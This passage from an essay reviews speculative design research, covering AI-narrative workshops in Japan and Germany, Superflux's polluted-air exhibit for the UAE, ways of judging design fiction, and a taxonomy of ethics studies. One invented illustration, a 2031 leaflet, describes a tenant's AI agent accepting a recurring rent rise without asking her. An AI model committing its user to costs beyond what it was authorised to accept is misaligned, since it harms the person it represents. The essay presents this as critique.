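*Republic of Salivation* belongs in the top row, where the public has no influence on the work. The Placebo loans belong one row lower, because Raby interviewed the adopters after she and Dunne had finished the objects.

Africatown Activation, in Seattle, is the only project that Farias and colleagues placed under "initiative". A grassroots group in a historically Black neighbourhood wanted to protect space for Black-owned businesses and low-income housing. In a series of workshops, residents reimagined the area with members of the development firm that had bought the land. The residents started the project and took part in every stage, but the firm had the final say over whether any of it would affect what got built.

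Farias and colleagues measured how much influence participants had, but recorded nothing about who they were except that they weren't designers. Prado and Oliveira's objection was about who the participants were. A project could qualify as shared authorship even if all its participants were graduates from one city. The sample is also not very broad geographically, with 55 of the 66 projects in Europe or North America.

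### AI stories from Japan and Germany

Japan and Germany are both rich countries, but people there tell different stories about machines. In *Exploring the Reflective Space of AI Narratives Through Speculative Design*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2023) used workshops in the two countries to study how AI narratives, the stories and ideas about AI that circulate in a culture, affect the futures that designers imagine.

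In the first of two studies, the researchers held three speculative design workshops where young design professionals made websites for fictional products and services. The researchers then analysed the websites with the actantial model, a tool from literary theory that identifies who in a story is pursuing what, who sets the task, who benefits, who helps and who stands in the way. Applied to a fictional AI service, the model shows whether the company, the state, the user or the machine is driving the story.

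The designers in both countries kept returning to the balance between human autonomy and automation, but they differed over who was in charge. In the German projects, companies led the introduction of AI systems that changed society and the way people deal with one another. The Japanese projects drew more on popular culture and the government's plans for the future. With only three workshops, it is hard to tell whether the difference is between countries or between groups. The finding is still plausible, and slightly awkward for participatory design, because people who design their own futures bring in ideas from others, including official ones.

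For the second study, the researchers surveyed 174 computer science students about the fictional products. The students mainly raised loss of privacy, ethical concerns, government control, surveillance and loss of free speech, much as the designers had. They paid more attention to each application's purpose and its effects on society than to AI as a technology. The style of the images differed between the countries, but this seemed to have little effect on the students' reflections. The images themselves strongly affected what the students thought of the products, so some of the reaction may have been to the pictures rather than the ideas behind them.

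Hohendanner, in a comment on the project, said that both groups were more critical of public stories about AI than governments or industry are. Hohendanner and colleagues have evidence that people engaged with these fictions and named concerns, but it is much less clear whether the concerns were new to them. Many computer science students in 2023 would have mentioned privacy and surveillance if asked about AI, and a survey about finished artefacts can't show what they would have said without seeing any.

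### Who comes to a workshop

The same research group had also tried the method with the general public. *Metaverse Perspectives from Japan* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2024) describes an eleven-hour workshop they ran over two days in August 2022. Its subject was the metaverse, a proposed network of connected virtual worlds. Groups researched the subject, imagined a future society, worked out the consequences of one idea and invented a product or service to go with it. They then wrote a magazine article from that future. Participants hoped the metaverse would help people overcome physical barriers, prepare for disasters and take part in politics, but their stories also raised doubts about technical fixes for social problems. Two of the four groups gave AI a prominent role.

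The participants did the imagining themselves, which answers part of the objection. But the researchers advertised through technology groups, university networks and a digital arts association, and they did not pay participants. Of the thirty-five people who registered, ten withdrew when a rise in Covid infections moved most of the event online, nine more did not attend, and sixteen took part. People who will spend eleven unpaid hours discussing virtual worlds are probably more interested in the subject than most people. This selection effect differs from the one Prado and Oliveira described, but it also narrows the range of futures imagined.

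The question of who takes part has remained an issue. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) reports on 31 people who signed up through the website of a Japanese science museum. They ranged from primary school age to over sixty, a wider range than in most studies, and six had never used generative AI. However, 27 said they were already interested in science and technology.

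In a December 2024 talk at the Deutsches Institut für Japanstudien, a German research institute in Tokyo, Hohendanner described a workshop there in which members of the public discussed a desirable future for generative AI in education, public services and the arts. The workshop was part of a larger comparison of public views in Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Including Nigeria answers Prado and Oliveira's criticism more directly than another workshop in Tokyo or Munich would.

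### Closer to the people who build AI

Participation has brought speculative work somewhat nearer to technologists. The 2023 workshops involved working designers, and some of the students in the survey will presumably go on to build AI systems. The researchers who led the discussions at the science museum were specialists in information technology or psychology who also study digital signs, so the ideas directly reached people in a related field. But the young designers were not working on a shared product that they could change soon afterward, and an engineer can agree that surveillance is a concern without acting on it.

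Another set of workshops in Germany and Japan dealt with smaller questions. In *(AI)ming For Harmony*, Chen, Seitz and colleagues explored AI teammates that help resolve conflicts between people at work. They asked when such a system may step in, how visible it should be and how much authority it can have without overriding the people involved. A product team could turn the answers into settings, for instance by making the AI wait until both sides have asked for it. Such answers are much closer to a specification than a general worry about autonomy is, but somebody with the power to adopt them still has to do so.

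The people most affected by a technology seldom attend the same workshop as the people who control it. Hohendanner's designers and students have some chance of influencing AI products, but they are not obviously the people those products harm. In Seattle, directly affected residents met with the developer that owned the land. An AI company could hold a similar meeting with rejected applicants or data labellers, but unless it agreed in advance to let them change something, it would be as free as the Seattle developer to listen and then build what it had planned.

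## Superflux and the polluted-air exhibit for the United Arab Emirates

The London design studio Superflux let officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) breathe samples of the air their cities might have in future. According to the studio, the next day their government announced a plan to invest billions in renewable energy. The case concerns energy rather than AI, but speculative designers can seldom point to a decision of this size, and enough government records exist to check the studio's account.

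### What the officials saw and smelled

Anab Jain and Jon Ardern started Superflux in 2009. According to Superflux's *The Future Energy Lab* (2017), the UAE's Ministry of Energy and the Prime Minister's Office commissioned the work so that ministers could experience several energy futures and test the consequences of each. The prime minister, the head of the cabinet, policy makers and the heads of utilities attended. A foresight company called Rorosoro supplied an energy simulator and a role-playing game. Superflux used the ministry's own data and projections to build a model of a future city, then took participants through five versions of it. A screen showed the costs, carbon emissions and "happiness index" of each.

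The studio also made objects from these futures. In one future, people were proud of their public transport, and tourists could buy a model of the Desert Falcon, a magnetic train from Abu Dhabi to London. Another future had a national award, the Order of the Emirates, for people who helped their communities use less energy. A hologram of a financial adviser explained the Tomorrow Fund, through which citizens would invest in their children's future and pay less if they treated the environment well.

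Superflux made samples of the air in 2020, 2028 and 2034 for a future called "Business as Usual", in which the United Arab Emirates kept burning fossil fuels. The samples contained particles, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone. In her April 2017 TED talk, *Why We Need to Imagine Different Futures*, Jain said that an official looking at a greener future told her he could not imagine people giving up their cars, and that he could never tell his own son to do so. She led the group to an object that gave off vapour from the samples. She said one whiff made the point better than any amount of data.

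Jain's account includes the official's objection but not what he said after smelling the air, so we can't tell from it whether he changed his mind about cars. Superflux calls the samples impossible to inhale even in small amounts, yet people in the world's most polluted cities breathe the outdoor air all day. The concentration was therefore probably unrealistic, even if the mixture was accurate, and an official could have been frightened by air that no projection had predicted.

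### What the government announced

On 10 January 2017 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, unveiled a national energy strategy to 2050. World Nuclear News' *UAE unveils long-term energy strategy* reports that it aimed to raise clean energy from 25% to 50% of the energy mix. The planned mix for 2050 was 44% renewables, 38% gas, 12% "clean coal" and 6% nuclear. Later that month the energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, said the 44% was a share of installed capacity, according to pv magazine's *WFES 2017* (2017). Solar panels produce nothing at night, so renewables would probably supply a smaller share of the electricity.

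Superflux writes that the government would invest $163 billion "in renewables", and The Independent's *UAE invests £134bn in renewables* describes the investment similarly. The official announcement, Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils UAE Energy Strategy for the next three decades* (2017), gives the same sum, AED600 billion, but describes it as investment to meet growing demand. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that the money would pay for renewable, nuclear and "clean fossil" energy.

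The coal in the plan doesn't fit well with the story that the exhibit's polluted air changed it. Natural gas met more than 90% of the country's energy needs at the time, and coal plants, even with modern filters, usually emit more sulphur dioxide and particles than gas plants, so coal would have been the obvious thing to remove. The government did later convert its Hassyan power complex from clean coal to gas, which the UAE government's *Updated UAE Energy Strategy 2050* lists among the events since the launch, but that came years after the exhibit.

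### How far planning had gone

The ministry described its planning in *UAE National Energy Strategy 2050*, a set of slides published by the International Renewable Energy Agency. The ministry formed a team in 2014 and spent 2015 collecting data and choosing a model. By the spring of 2016 it was comparing five scenarios, which ran from business as usual to "Climate Force", in which energy demand was 46% lower.

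The ministry ranked the scenarios with an index weighted 40% for energy security, 30% for affordability, and 15% each for sustainability and happiness. A scenario called 50@50 came first, even when the modellers varied economic growth, population and gas prices. The strategy Sheikh Mohammed announced had the same main targets as this scenario, 50% clean energy and a 40% cut in demand.

The UAE Ministry of Energy and Infrastructure says it created the lab to stress-test these targets, and it invited 36 organisations. IRENA's *Scenarios for the Energy Transition* gives the same order of work, with the lab after the ranking and just before the launch. The ministry's *UAE's National Energy Strategy* (2021) describes the "visualization tool" and the game as the way the ministry launched the strategy. Superflux's five worlds were probably the ministry's five scenarios, since the studio worked from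 the ministry's projections and one world had the same name as one of the scenarios.

The government announced its energy plan one day after the exhibit, so the exhibit probably contributed little to the plan's contents. A 33-year energy mix that specifies a 6% share for nuclear power would have taken much longer than a day to draw up.

The ministry's timeline ends with stakeholder meetings and a launch event in April and May 2016, but the launch took place in January 2017. The slides include no reason for the delay, so other details of the plan may have changed in those months.

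### Other reasons for the same decision

There were good reasons to expect a target like this one even without the ministry's ranking. In November 2015, Dubai set its own target of 75% clean energy by 2050, which its utility, DEWA, announced in *Mohammed bin Rashid launches AED 50 bn Dubai Clean Energy Strategy* (2015). Sheikh Mohammed launched both plans. The UAE as a whole had been aiming for 30% clean power by 2030, and a consultant told The National that the industry had expected the renewable targets to rise.

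Solar power had also become cheap, and the ministry put record low solar prices into its model. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the climate minister, said in the World Economic Forum's *UAE Takes Lead on Tackling Climate Change and Environmental Crises* (2019) that renewables had been too expensive fifteen years earlier but could now undercut gas. Al Mazrouei wrote in *The Role of New Technology* that energy security and affordability were high priorities, alongside the long-term aim of cleaner energy, when the ministry discussed the strategy with stakeholders.

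Several of these explanations could be true together. Separating them would take records that the government doesn't appear to have published.

| Explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The exhibit raised the target | A draft from the week before the lab with a lower figure |
| The ministry had already chosen | The same draft with 50% in it |
| Cheap solar power made the difference | Model runs with older prices in which another scenario wins |
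| The federal government followed Dubai | Letters between the two about the national figure |
| The country wanted to rely less on gas | Cabinet minutes about gas supplies |
| The game persuaded people, not the air | Participants' opinions before and after each part of the day |

The exhibit could also have made stakeholders more willing to accept the strategy, which the 50% figure would not show. Each emirate sets many of its own policies, and IRENA notes that the results would not be accepted without strong collaboration and validation by stakeholders. A utility manager who arrived opposed to the strategy, for example, might have left willing to go along with it. That change would be useful to a ministry, though probably too small to feature in a conference talk. It also fits the ministry's own account, in which the lab brought out the obstacles to meeting the targets. Checking this would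 require comparing what the 36 organisations said before and after.

The 50% target in the strategy isn't evidence of the exhibit's influence, because it was in the ministry's model before the lab. Superflux invented the Order of the Emirates and the Tomorrow Fund, so if either had appeared in government policy a year later, the exhibit would be the most likely source. Superflux doesn't report that the government adopted either one.

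Later events give little support to the idea that the exhibit changed UAE policy. A Khalifa University study of satellite data from 2003 to 2023 found that nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, two of the gases in Superflux's samples, had fallen after rising for a decade (The National, 2025). Diana Francis, one of the researchers, credited tighter air quality rules and vehicle standards in the UAE from the mid-2010s, along with investment in renewables and gas. Some of those measures probably predate the lab. The government's revised *UAE Energy Strategy 2050* now aims to triple the contribution of renewables by 2030, which looks like a continuation of its earlier policy.

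The records show that an unusually powerful audience engaged with the exhibit. A decision followed, but the only evidence linking it to the exhibit is the order of events.

### What the designers claim

In her TED talk, Jain said, "We don't know what part our future experiences played in this decision." She then added that the government had changed its energy policy "to mitigate such a scenario", which partly undercuts that caution. Superflux writes on its project page that the work produced insights "toward the goal of achieving" the strategy, which could be true even if the studio had no part in choosing the target.

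Other versions are bolder. In a May 2017 post, *Can Speculative Evidence Inform Decision Making?*, Jain counted the lab among projects that had become "powerful catalysts for directly informing energy policy". TED's podcast episode *How to re-spark your imagination* (2024) omits the caveat. In it, Jain asked listeners to imagine trying to get ministers to invest in renewable energy, then described the whiff of air. She did not say that the ministers invested because of it, but most listeners would probably assume so.

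She has similar stories about companies. In a 2024 interview with the RSA, a British society for the arts and commerce, she described a chief executive who took her leaders to India, after which they made "some momentous decisions". She also said that many chief executives at a New York climate event had decided to act. She named neither the companies nor the decisions. Any studio would retell the projects that seemed to work, and without knowing how many exhibits led to nothing, we can't tell how often the method succeeds.

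### Drones, voice assistants and a talking river

Superflux claims less for its work on AI and connected devices. For *Drone Aviary*, the studio built several drones and imagined a city that had got used to them. The Nightwatchman logs children who play football where it isn't allowed. Madison is a floating advertising disc that seems to have information about the viewer's holiday plans. The film *Uninvited Guests* follows an elderly man who learns to fool the smart devices that monitor him. The British innovation foundation Nesta picked it out as a good example of design fiction close to everyday life.

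Michelle Thorne and Jon Rogers of Mozilla's Open IoT Studio commissioned *Our Friends Electric*, a Superflux film about voice assistants. *The Craftocene*, a page on Superflux's site, describes how the film uses three fictional devices to explore other forms that voice AI could take and the relationships people might have with it. The European Patent Office acquired the work in 2021. The office regularly deals with inventors, but it doesn't decide what voice assistants should be like.

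In an older list of achievements, Superflux says that its visions of future rail travel led to new policies for the British government. It says only that its films on connected devices and remote healthcare "challenge the industry perceptions", without naming a company whose perceptions changed or a device that was designed differently. Jain told the TED podcast about a larger effort inside an unnamed organisation, which gave 150,000 employees a toolkit for telling stories about the future. She said they could all start creating stories with it, but she didn't say what the organisation did afterwards.

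Jain has worked at Nokia and at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. In September 2026 she won the London Design Festival's Design Innovation Medal. Rima Sabina Aouf interviewed her for Dezeen in *"In these conditions, how can we be optimistic?" asks Anab Jain* (2026) and found her gloomy about the short term. Jain listed wildfires, wars, energy problems and social disruption from AI, and described a world in which possibilities were narrowing. She places her hope in keeping many futures open, so that people can still imagine and test alternatives.

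Jain's own alternative for AI is the *Ecological Intelligence Agency*, which the Design Museum in London showed in 2025. AI usually uses up natural resources, and Jain wanted to put it to work for rivers instead. Superflux gave a large language model ecological reports and residents' social media posts about the River Roding in Essex, then told it to speak for the river in a style borrowed from Romantic ballads and London's spoken-word poets. Aouf writes that hearing it can be deeply moving.

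Aouf does describe Superflux's influence on other designers. Jain recalls that when she proposed "more-than-human" design in 2018, nobody knew what she was talking about. Aouf now finds it difficult to name a critical design thesis that doesn't touch on the idea, but doesn't mention any company that has changed an AI product because of Superflux's work.

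## How speculative work is judged: five reviews of a paper that does not exist

A jury can give a design studio a medal without knowing whether the studio's work changed any company's products. Academic reviewers are in a similar position when a researcher submits a design fiction to a conference, and they often disagree about what makes one good. Most studies of speculative design appear at HCI conferences, so these disagreements affect which studies get published.

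In *Evaluating Design Fiction*, Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020) imagined a conference paper whose authors interview a marginalised group, invent at least eight products in response, and discuss them at length with quotations from continental philosophers. They then wrote five reviews of it.

They took the idea from the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who reviewed books that nobody had written. In *Research Through Design Fiction*, Blythe (2014) had already written abstracts for imaginary studies of prototypes that nobody had built. To get the style right, he first analysed the abstracts of a hundred real papers on research through design, a field in which researchers learn about a subject by making things. The word "design" appeared 451 times in those abstracts and "evaluation" three times.

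Baumer and colleagues call their reviews caricatures because they exaggerated features of real ones. The reviews illustrate the standards that experts bring to this work but can't show how common each standard is.

### From definite reject to definite accept

Conferences of this kind usually ask three experts to score a paper from 1 (definite reject) to 5 (definite accept), and a chair summarises their reviews. The invented chair panicked about the deadline, asked too many people and got five reviews. All five reviewers rated themselves as experts, so the chair couldn't just trust whoever knew most.

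Reviewer 4 recommends definite rejection and is rude about it. Reviewer 4 says that a few interviews don't make an ethnography and that the authors expect credit for choosing a worthy cause. The authors claim that their fictions "open up" a design space, but Reviewer 4 sees no evidence that a bad idea now will help somebody have a good one later. Reviewer 4 also doubts that the work will provoke anyone, since the engineers will be in other sessions and the people who enjoy this sort of thing already agree with it. The reviewer adds that twenty years of critical design have produced only a list of publications and a few books.

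Reviewer 4 is in effect rejecting the whole tradition of critical and speculative design. Baumer and colleagues call the review's tone offensive and say a good chair would ask the reviewer to soften it. But Reviewer 4 is also the only one of the five who asks whether the work reaches people who build technology. Baumer and colleagues partly concede the point, admitting that critical design may mostly console people who share its concerns.

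Reviewer 1 likes the topic and the writing but would possibly reject the paper, applying standards from literary theory. The fictions have no characters, plot or tension, so Reviewer 1 hardly considers them fictions, and they ignore race, gender, sexuality and class. Reviewer 1 also wants the authors to declare their gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which is awkward at a conference where authors are supposed to be anonymous. The review adds that a reference list made up mostly of white men is reason enough to reject the paper. Baumer and colleagues call this position highly debatable, even within literary theory.

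Literary standards need not lead to that verdict. A reader who applies them asks which assumptions about the technology a story brings out and how thoroughly it follows the consequences. Events must have causes and people must behave believably, but the future doesn't have to be likely. Baumer and colleagues compare *Ambition*, a short film for the European Space Agency in which a teacher tells a student about the Rosetta space mission, with *A Day Made of Glass*, a film by the glassmaker Corning in which the people and their actions are generic. *Ambition* gives a literary critic much more to analyze.

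Reviewer 2 gives a neutral score and plenty of advice. The reviewer thinks the most plausible fictions, numbers 3 and 4, could almost be product proposals, and asks why they weren't built or at least shown to users. The reviewer also finds numbers 2 and 7 flippant, and tells the authors to work harder and to cite Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum. The review resembles a studio critique, or "crit", in which an art student shows work to a teacher or classmates for five to fifty minutes. Crits go back to nineteenth-century architectural apprenticeships and are meant to help the student improve, whereas a conference has to accept or reject the paper.

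Reviewer 5 would possibly accept the paper, and wants to know what users think but doesn't much care what designers think will happen in the future. The review asks for the exact wording of the prompts, how the researchers translated them, and why the authors didn't take their fictions back to the participants to check that they had understood them. Reviewer 5 raises the score after reading the authors' reply, but still isn't persuaded that the study design was the best one. These are the standards of user studies, where a fiction is a way of getting people to talk. In one real study that Baumer and colleagues mention, older amateur writers wrote stories about tracking technology, and researchers read them for hopes and worries, so the stories didn't have to be good literature.

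Reviewer 3 recommends definite acceptance because the paper gives designers concrete, reusable ideas. The reviewer's only complaint is that the authors should have said which ones to pursue. This standard comes from scenarios and personas, short accounts of invented users that design teams use to work out requirements. A team with good scenarios for a cash machine can check whether it could ever pay out before the customer has entered a PIN. Reviewer 3 is probably the closest of the five to what a product team would want, but doesn't consider whether the product should exist.

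The chair then gets the scores wrong, giving Reviewer 3 a 4 and later describing Reviewer 3 as on the fence, though Reviewer 2 was the neutral one. Baumer and colleagues don't say whether this is a mistake or a joke about chairs.

### Six ways to judge the same work

None of the reviewers treats the fictions as thought experiments, the sixth approach that Baumer and colleagues describe. Galileo used thought experiments to reason about falling bodies, and philosophers use them often. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues that imagining a scene can give someone a justified new belief about the real world, although the method is fallible. If she is right, Reviewer 2's request for prototypes and Reviewer 5's request for checks with participants both ask for evidence that a thought experiment doesn't need. Baumer and colleagues add that a story about a bridge is not enough to justify building one.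 They think stories teach more about society, partly because stories help to shape it.

| Frame | What a reviewer would ask | What would count as evidence | Invented review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical design | Does the work question something people take for granted? | The work, with an argument about the assumption it exposes | Reviewer 4, who rejects the tradition |
| Literary analysis | What does the story reveal about the technology, and does it follow the consequences through? | A close reading of the characters, events and imagined world | Reviewer 1 |
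| Studio critique | How could the designer take this further? | The work so far and the designer's explanation of it | Reviewer 2 |
| User studies | What do people's reactions reveal about their values, hopes and worries? | Exact prompts, recorded responses and participants' corrections | Reviewer 5 |
| Scenarios and personas | What should a team build or avoid building? | Requirements that follow from a believable account of use | Reviewer 3 |
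| Thought experiments | Which beliefs about people and computers does the imagined case bring into the open? | Reasoning that other people can follow and dispute | None |

Baumer and colleagues want reviewers to choose the frame that fits the kind of knowledge an author claims to offer. They think reviewers should not criticise a provocation for lacking users, just as they should not criticise a small interview study for lacking statistical significance. They treat entertainment and company publicity separately because neither mainly aims at knowledge. An imagined space station can promote a company's plans, as when Jeff Bezos presented huge rotating stations with perfect weather in 2019. It can also criticise such plans, as in the film *Elysium*, where the rich live on a similar station and everyone else is left on a ruined Earth.

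The rule has a weakness, because authors can change their claims afterwards. Someone whose user study went badly could say it was a thought experiment all along. Reviewers can apply the rule fairly only if authors say at the start what they are offering.

### A leaflet from 2031

Suppose a designer makes a four-page leaflet called *Your Assistant Said Yes*, written as if by a housing advice office in 2031. It is for tenants whose AI agent has made an agreement with their landlord's AI agent. In its example, Denise wakes up to find that her agent has accepted a rent rise of £60 a month in return for a quicker boiler repair. She has seven days to object, which costs £25, and the form asks whether she was asleep when the agreement was made. The leaflet says that landlords no longer read these agreements either, and it advises Denise to ask her landlord what he intended.

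As critical design, the leaflet does well. People tend to assume that an agent which saves them effort is acting for them, and Denise's rent gives them a reason to doubt it. The leaflet also works as a thought experiment, because it separates agreeing to something from knowing what one has agreed to, and the designer can do that without asking any tenants. A product manager judging it as a scenario could take from it the rule that the agent must never accept a recurring cost without asking. A team could test software against that rule, much as it could test the cash machine.

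A literary critic would be less kind, and would point out that the advice about the landlord contradicts the sentence before it, that the leaflet tells us nothing about Denise beyond her boiler, and that it leaves out tenants who can't afford £25. The leaflet fails as a user study because the designer hasn't shown it to anyone. If she shows it to twelve tenants and records that most of them mind the fee more than the agent, it becomes a reasonable small study, even if the writing is still clumsy. In a studio critique, a teacher might tell her to cut the joke about being asleep or to build the whole leaflet around it, without passing or failing the work.

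Suppose the designer fixes everything. She gives Denise a past and a sister who can't pay the fee, she removes the contradiction, and the twelve tenants confirm that she has understood them. The leaflet would then satisfy every reviewer except Reviewer 4, but perhaps nobody who builds AI agents has seen it. Even if forty engineers read and admired it, the designer could meet every standard in the table without finding out whether any of them had added an approval step.

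A text that would be worthless as design fiction can still change a design. A company lawyer might send the team a badly written email about a tenant and a boiler, and they might add the approval step by Friday.

### What real reviewers did

Real reviewers can disagree roughly as much as the invented ones. In *Peer review and design fiction*, Lindley and Coulton (2016) examined the reviews of three papers that Lindley had written with various colleagues. An earlier version lists a third author, Dr Emmett L. Brown of Hill Valley University, the inventor in the *Back to the Future* films. That version also quoted the reviewers, but Lindley and Coulton redacted the quotations before publication because the executive committee of SIGCHI, which sponsors the main HCI conferences, asked them to.

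One of the papers, *Game of Drones*, described a game in which people at home use council drones to help enforce parking rules. The authors had invented the system, the user study and the results, and they said so near the end. One reviewer gave the paper 2 out of 5, was confused by this admission and asked whether the video was doctored. The other gave it 4.5, praised the game as exciting and good for society, and gave no sign of noticing that it was fictional.

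The paper was supposed to make researchers think about the social and ethical side of drones, but the reviewer who liked it most came away keen on the game. In the debate about quality, this is the closest thing to evidence that such work affects specialists, and it shows only engagement. Neither reviewer's reported comments mention the concerns the paper was meant to raise.

For another paper, four researchers watched *Her*, the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI operating system, and drew lessons from it for mobile devices. Its reviewers gave it 1, 1, 4 and 5. One low score came from a reviewer who had done about two years of fieldwork, resented the use of the word "ethnography" and, in Lindley and Coulton's view, hadn't grasped the method. The other came from a reviewer who understood the method well. Lindley and Coulton agree that the conference was right to reject the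 paper, and a revised version later appeared elsewhere.

The third paper, about fictional research papers, got into the main HCI conference, but its reviewers found it hard to judge even though they knew design fiction well. Lindley and Coulton mostly blame unfamiliarity for reviewers' difficulties, which implies that reviewing will get easier as the method spreads. Familiarity may help reviewers who can't tell that a drone is fictional, but it won't help much when reviewers understand the work and want different things from it, as the experts in the 2020 caricatures do.

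### Newer lists of what makes it good

The HCI researchers Jeffrey and Shaowen Bardzell asked in 2013 what makes a design critical. They found Dunne and Raby's split between affirmative and critical design too crude for judging particular works. For them, a project is critical to the extent that it offers a new way of seeing some part of life as a whole. It should also rest on theory, proceed through dialogue, improve the public's cultural competence and recognise its own power and limits. The criterion of cultural competence concerns an effect on the public rather than on designers. The Bardzells' main tool is close reading. In *Speculating for Epiplexity*, Hu (2026) objects that such readings stay tied to individual cases and are hard to generalise.

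In a doctoral thesis at the University of Siegen, Ringfort-Felner (2026) collected the qualities that scholars associate with good speculation from 63 theoretical and methodological publications. There are nine, in three groups:

- the speculation should be fictional, critical and socio-political;
- people should be able to experience it, and it should provoke thought;
- the process should be grounded, participative, reflective and playful.

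Hu notes that the criteria can conflict, since a very fictional work may lose its grounding. Provoking thought is the criterion closest to an effect on an audience, but it concerns what people think rather than what they do next.

Cardenas Cordova, Kelly and Rezayan (2025), in *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process*, studied how researchers do this work rather than how good it is. They screened 1,684 publications, reviewed 52, and found four common phases: select, explore, transform and provoke. They warn that some people use the label for any work about the future, even when it has no critical purpose. They also report that the lack of a common foundation makes speculative design hard to evaluate. Their sequence ends with provocation, and they left out work in industry, where a researcher might have followed a product afterwards.

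Hu tries to explain why some provocations teach people more than others, with an idea from a 2025 machine-learning paper by Finzi and colleagues. Take some data *X* and an observer with a limited amount of computing time, *t*. The shortest description of the data that this observer can manage has two parts:

*L*ₜ(*X*) = *S*ₜ(*X*) + *H*ₜ(*X*)

*S* is the length of the model, meaning the patterns the observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues call it epiplexity. *H* is everything left over, which looks like noise to that observer. A string of random digits is almost all *H*.

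Hu uses this only as an analogy and doesn't calculate it for any design. A viewer also has limited time and attention, and learns something from a good speculation that applies elsewhere, such as who gains from a system or who can challenge its decisions. Hu sorts speculations by how much they teach and how much they surprise:

| | Little surprise, or a manageable amount | A great deal of surprise |
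|---|---|---|
| **Much to learn** | Structured provocation: a design for public camera cars whose decisions people can dispute | Buried treasure: an uncomfortable object whose point takes longer than a 30-second gallery visit |
| **Little to learn** | Familiar extrapolation: a voice assistant that is merely smarter | Aestheticized noise: a facial-recognition nightmare with no account of who runs it or why |

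People leave the facial-recognition nightmare thinking that surveillance is bad, which they thought already.

Hu suggests that reviewers ask whether the lesson would survive a change in the superficial details. If drones replaced the camera cars, people would still need a way to dispute what the machine decided. The leaflet passes this test when Denise's rent becomes a phone contract. It also passes when her AI agent becomes a human letting agent. That result is more awkward, because lawyers have long had rules about when a representative's promise binds the person represented, so the leaflet's lesson may be sound but have little to do with AI. That could even make it more useful to a product team, which would have existing rules to adapt.

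Hu acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework and that the examples are meant to illustrate it. Hu writes that it would fail if observers couldn't agree on what there was to learn, or if speculations made with its checklist taught people no more than speculations made without it. Passing both tests wouldn't show that people use what they learned, because someone who can explain a lesson a year later may never have applied it at work.

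### Whether effect is a fair test

Many people who make speculative work would say that asking about its effect misunderstands it. In *The Ultimate Measure of Success for Speculative Design is to Disappear Completely*, Lindley and Green argue that such work produces a different kind of knowledge from science. They borrow the design researcher William Gaver's description of this knowledge as "provisional, aspirational and contingent". It depends on its context and raises questions without answering them. They think researchers will never validate it the way scientists validate a theory, and want to try only because they live in a society that takes science as its model of knowledge.

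They are right that no experiment could prove the leaflet true, but whether it changed anyone's work is a separate, factual question. A researcher can ask what a poem's readers did, even though a poem can't be falsified. Hu describes a proposal by the behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon to run controlled experiments on how people respond to simulated future technologies. Such experiments would not try to test whether a speculative work is true, but they would only measure people's responses during the experiment. Somebody would still have to find out what an engineer did the following month.

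Lindley and Green also measure success by an effect, and a very large one. They hope speculative ways of thinking will become so normal that nobody needs a separate name for them. This would be hard to recognise, because a practice would disappear from conference programmes whether everyone had absorbed it or abandoned it. To tell which had happened, someone would have to compare ordinary design meetings from before and after.

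Other practitioners explicitly ask that speculative work have effects. Auger, Hanna and Mitrović (2021), in *Guidelines for "Good" Speculative Design*, tell designers to choose a clear purpose and then try to "create action in the real world". They warn against one-liners and obvious provocations, which spread easily and create an "illusion of success". Auger had learned this from the press coverage of his carnivorous robots. The guidelines don't specify what kind of action would count or who should check.

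Baumer and colleagues' rule that the standard should fit the claim settles much of the dispute, although they never apply it to effects. Under this rule, a designer who says only that the leaflet raises a question should have to defend the question, while a company that promises more responsible AI should have to provide evidence about its engineers. Hu similarly asks for broader support when an author makes broader claims.

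Even so, judging all speculative work by its effect on products could favour work that provokes less discussion. Ringfort-Felner spent 18 months working with a car company on the future of self-driving cars, and found that business aims pulled the speculation towards product ideas. The speculations that most resembled existing products and services were less effective at starting discussion and exposing assumptions than the more provocative ones. Reviewers 2 and 3 would probably have preferred the tamer ones, and so might anyone counting changed products, since companies can most easily adopt ideas close to what they already sell.

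## Thirty-two studies of speculation and ethics compared

People planning a speculative workshop must decide whether to make an object or write a story, and whether participants should help make it. *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) compares 32 published studies to see how such choices relate to the ethical discussion that follows. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, use "Design Futures" as a collective name for speculative design, design fiction and similar practices. They say they weren't trying to find the most effective way to handle the ethics of a technology.

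### From 836 records to 32 studies

The researchers searched Scopus, a broad academic database, and the ACM Digital Library, the main archive for computing research, for papers that mentioned ethics together with speculation and design, with design fiction, or with experiential futures, which are staged encounters with a possible future. After removing duplicates, they had 836 records. According to the paper's text, they screened all 836 by title, keywords and abstract, but the flow chart shows that they first dropped 250 uncited papers. They read 98 papers in full and kept 32, published between 2014 and 2024.

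Each of the 32 studies had to report a real project about a technology, with ethical reflection as a central aim. Some of the 66 papers rejected after a full reading presented a fiction without explaining how it was made, and others were purely theoretical. Thirteen of the 32 call themselves design fiction, ten speculative design, and only one critical design. Most were workshops that lasted a few hours. They include Hohendanner and colleagues' two studies from Japan and Germany, Microsoft's card game Judgment Call, and a classroom study led by Eric Baumer. An earlier review by Cardenas Cordova and colleagues covered only work that called itself speculative design and didn't examine ethical reflection.

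### Stages and outputs

Mauri and colleagues divide the work into five stages. During exploration, people learn about the technology and its setting, for instance by interviewing experts. During generation, the only stage found in all 32 studies, they create an imagined future. During interaction, people encounter that future in an interview, at an exhibition or by living with an object for a while, and during reflection they discuss it or write about it. During analysis, the researchers then study the transcripts and other material. Mauri and colleagues counted this last stage only where participants had not already stated the ethical issues themselves.

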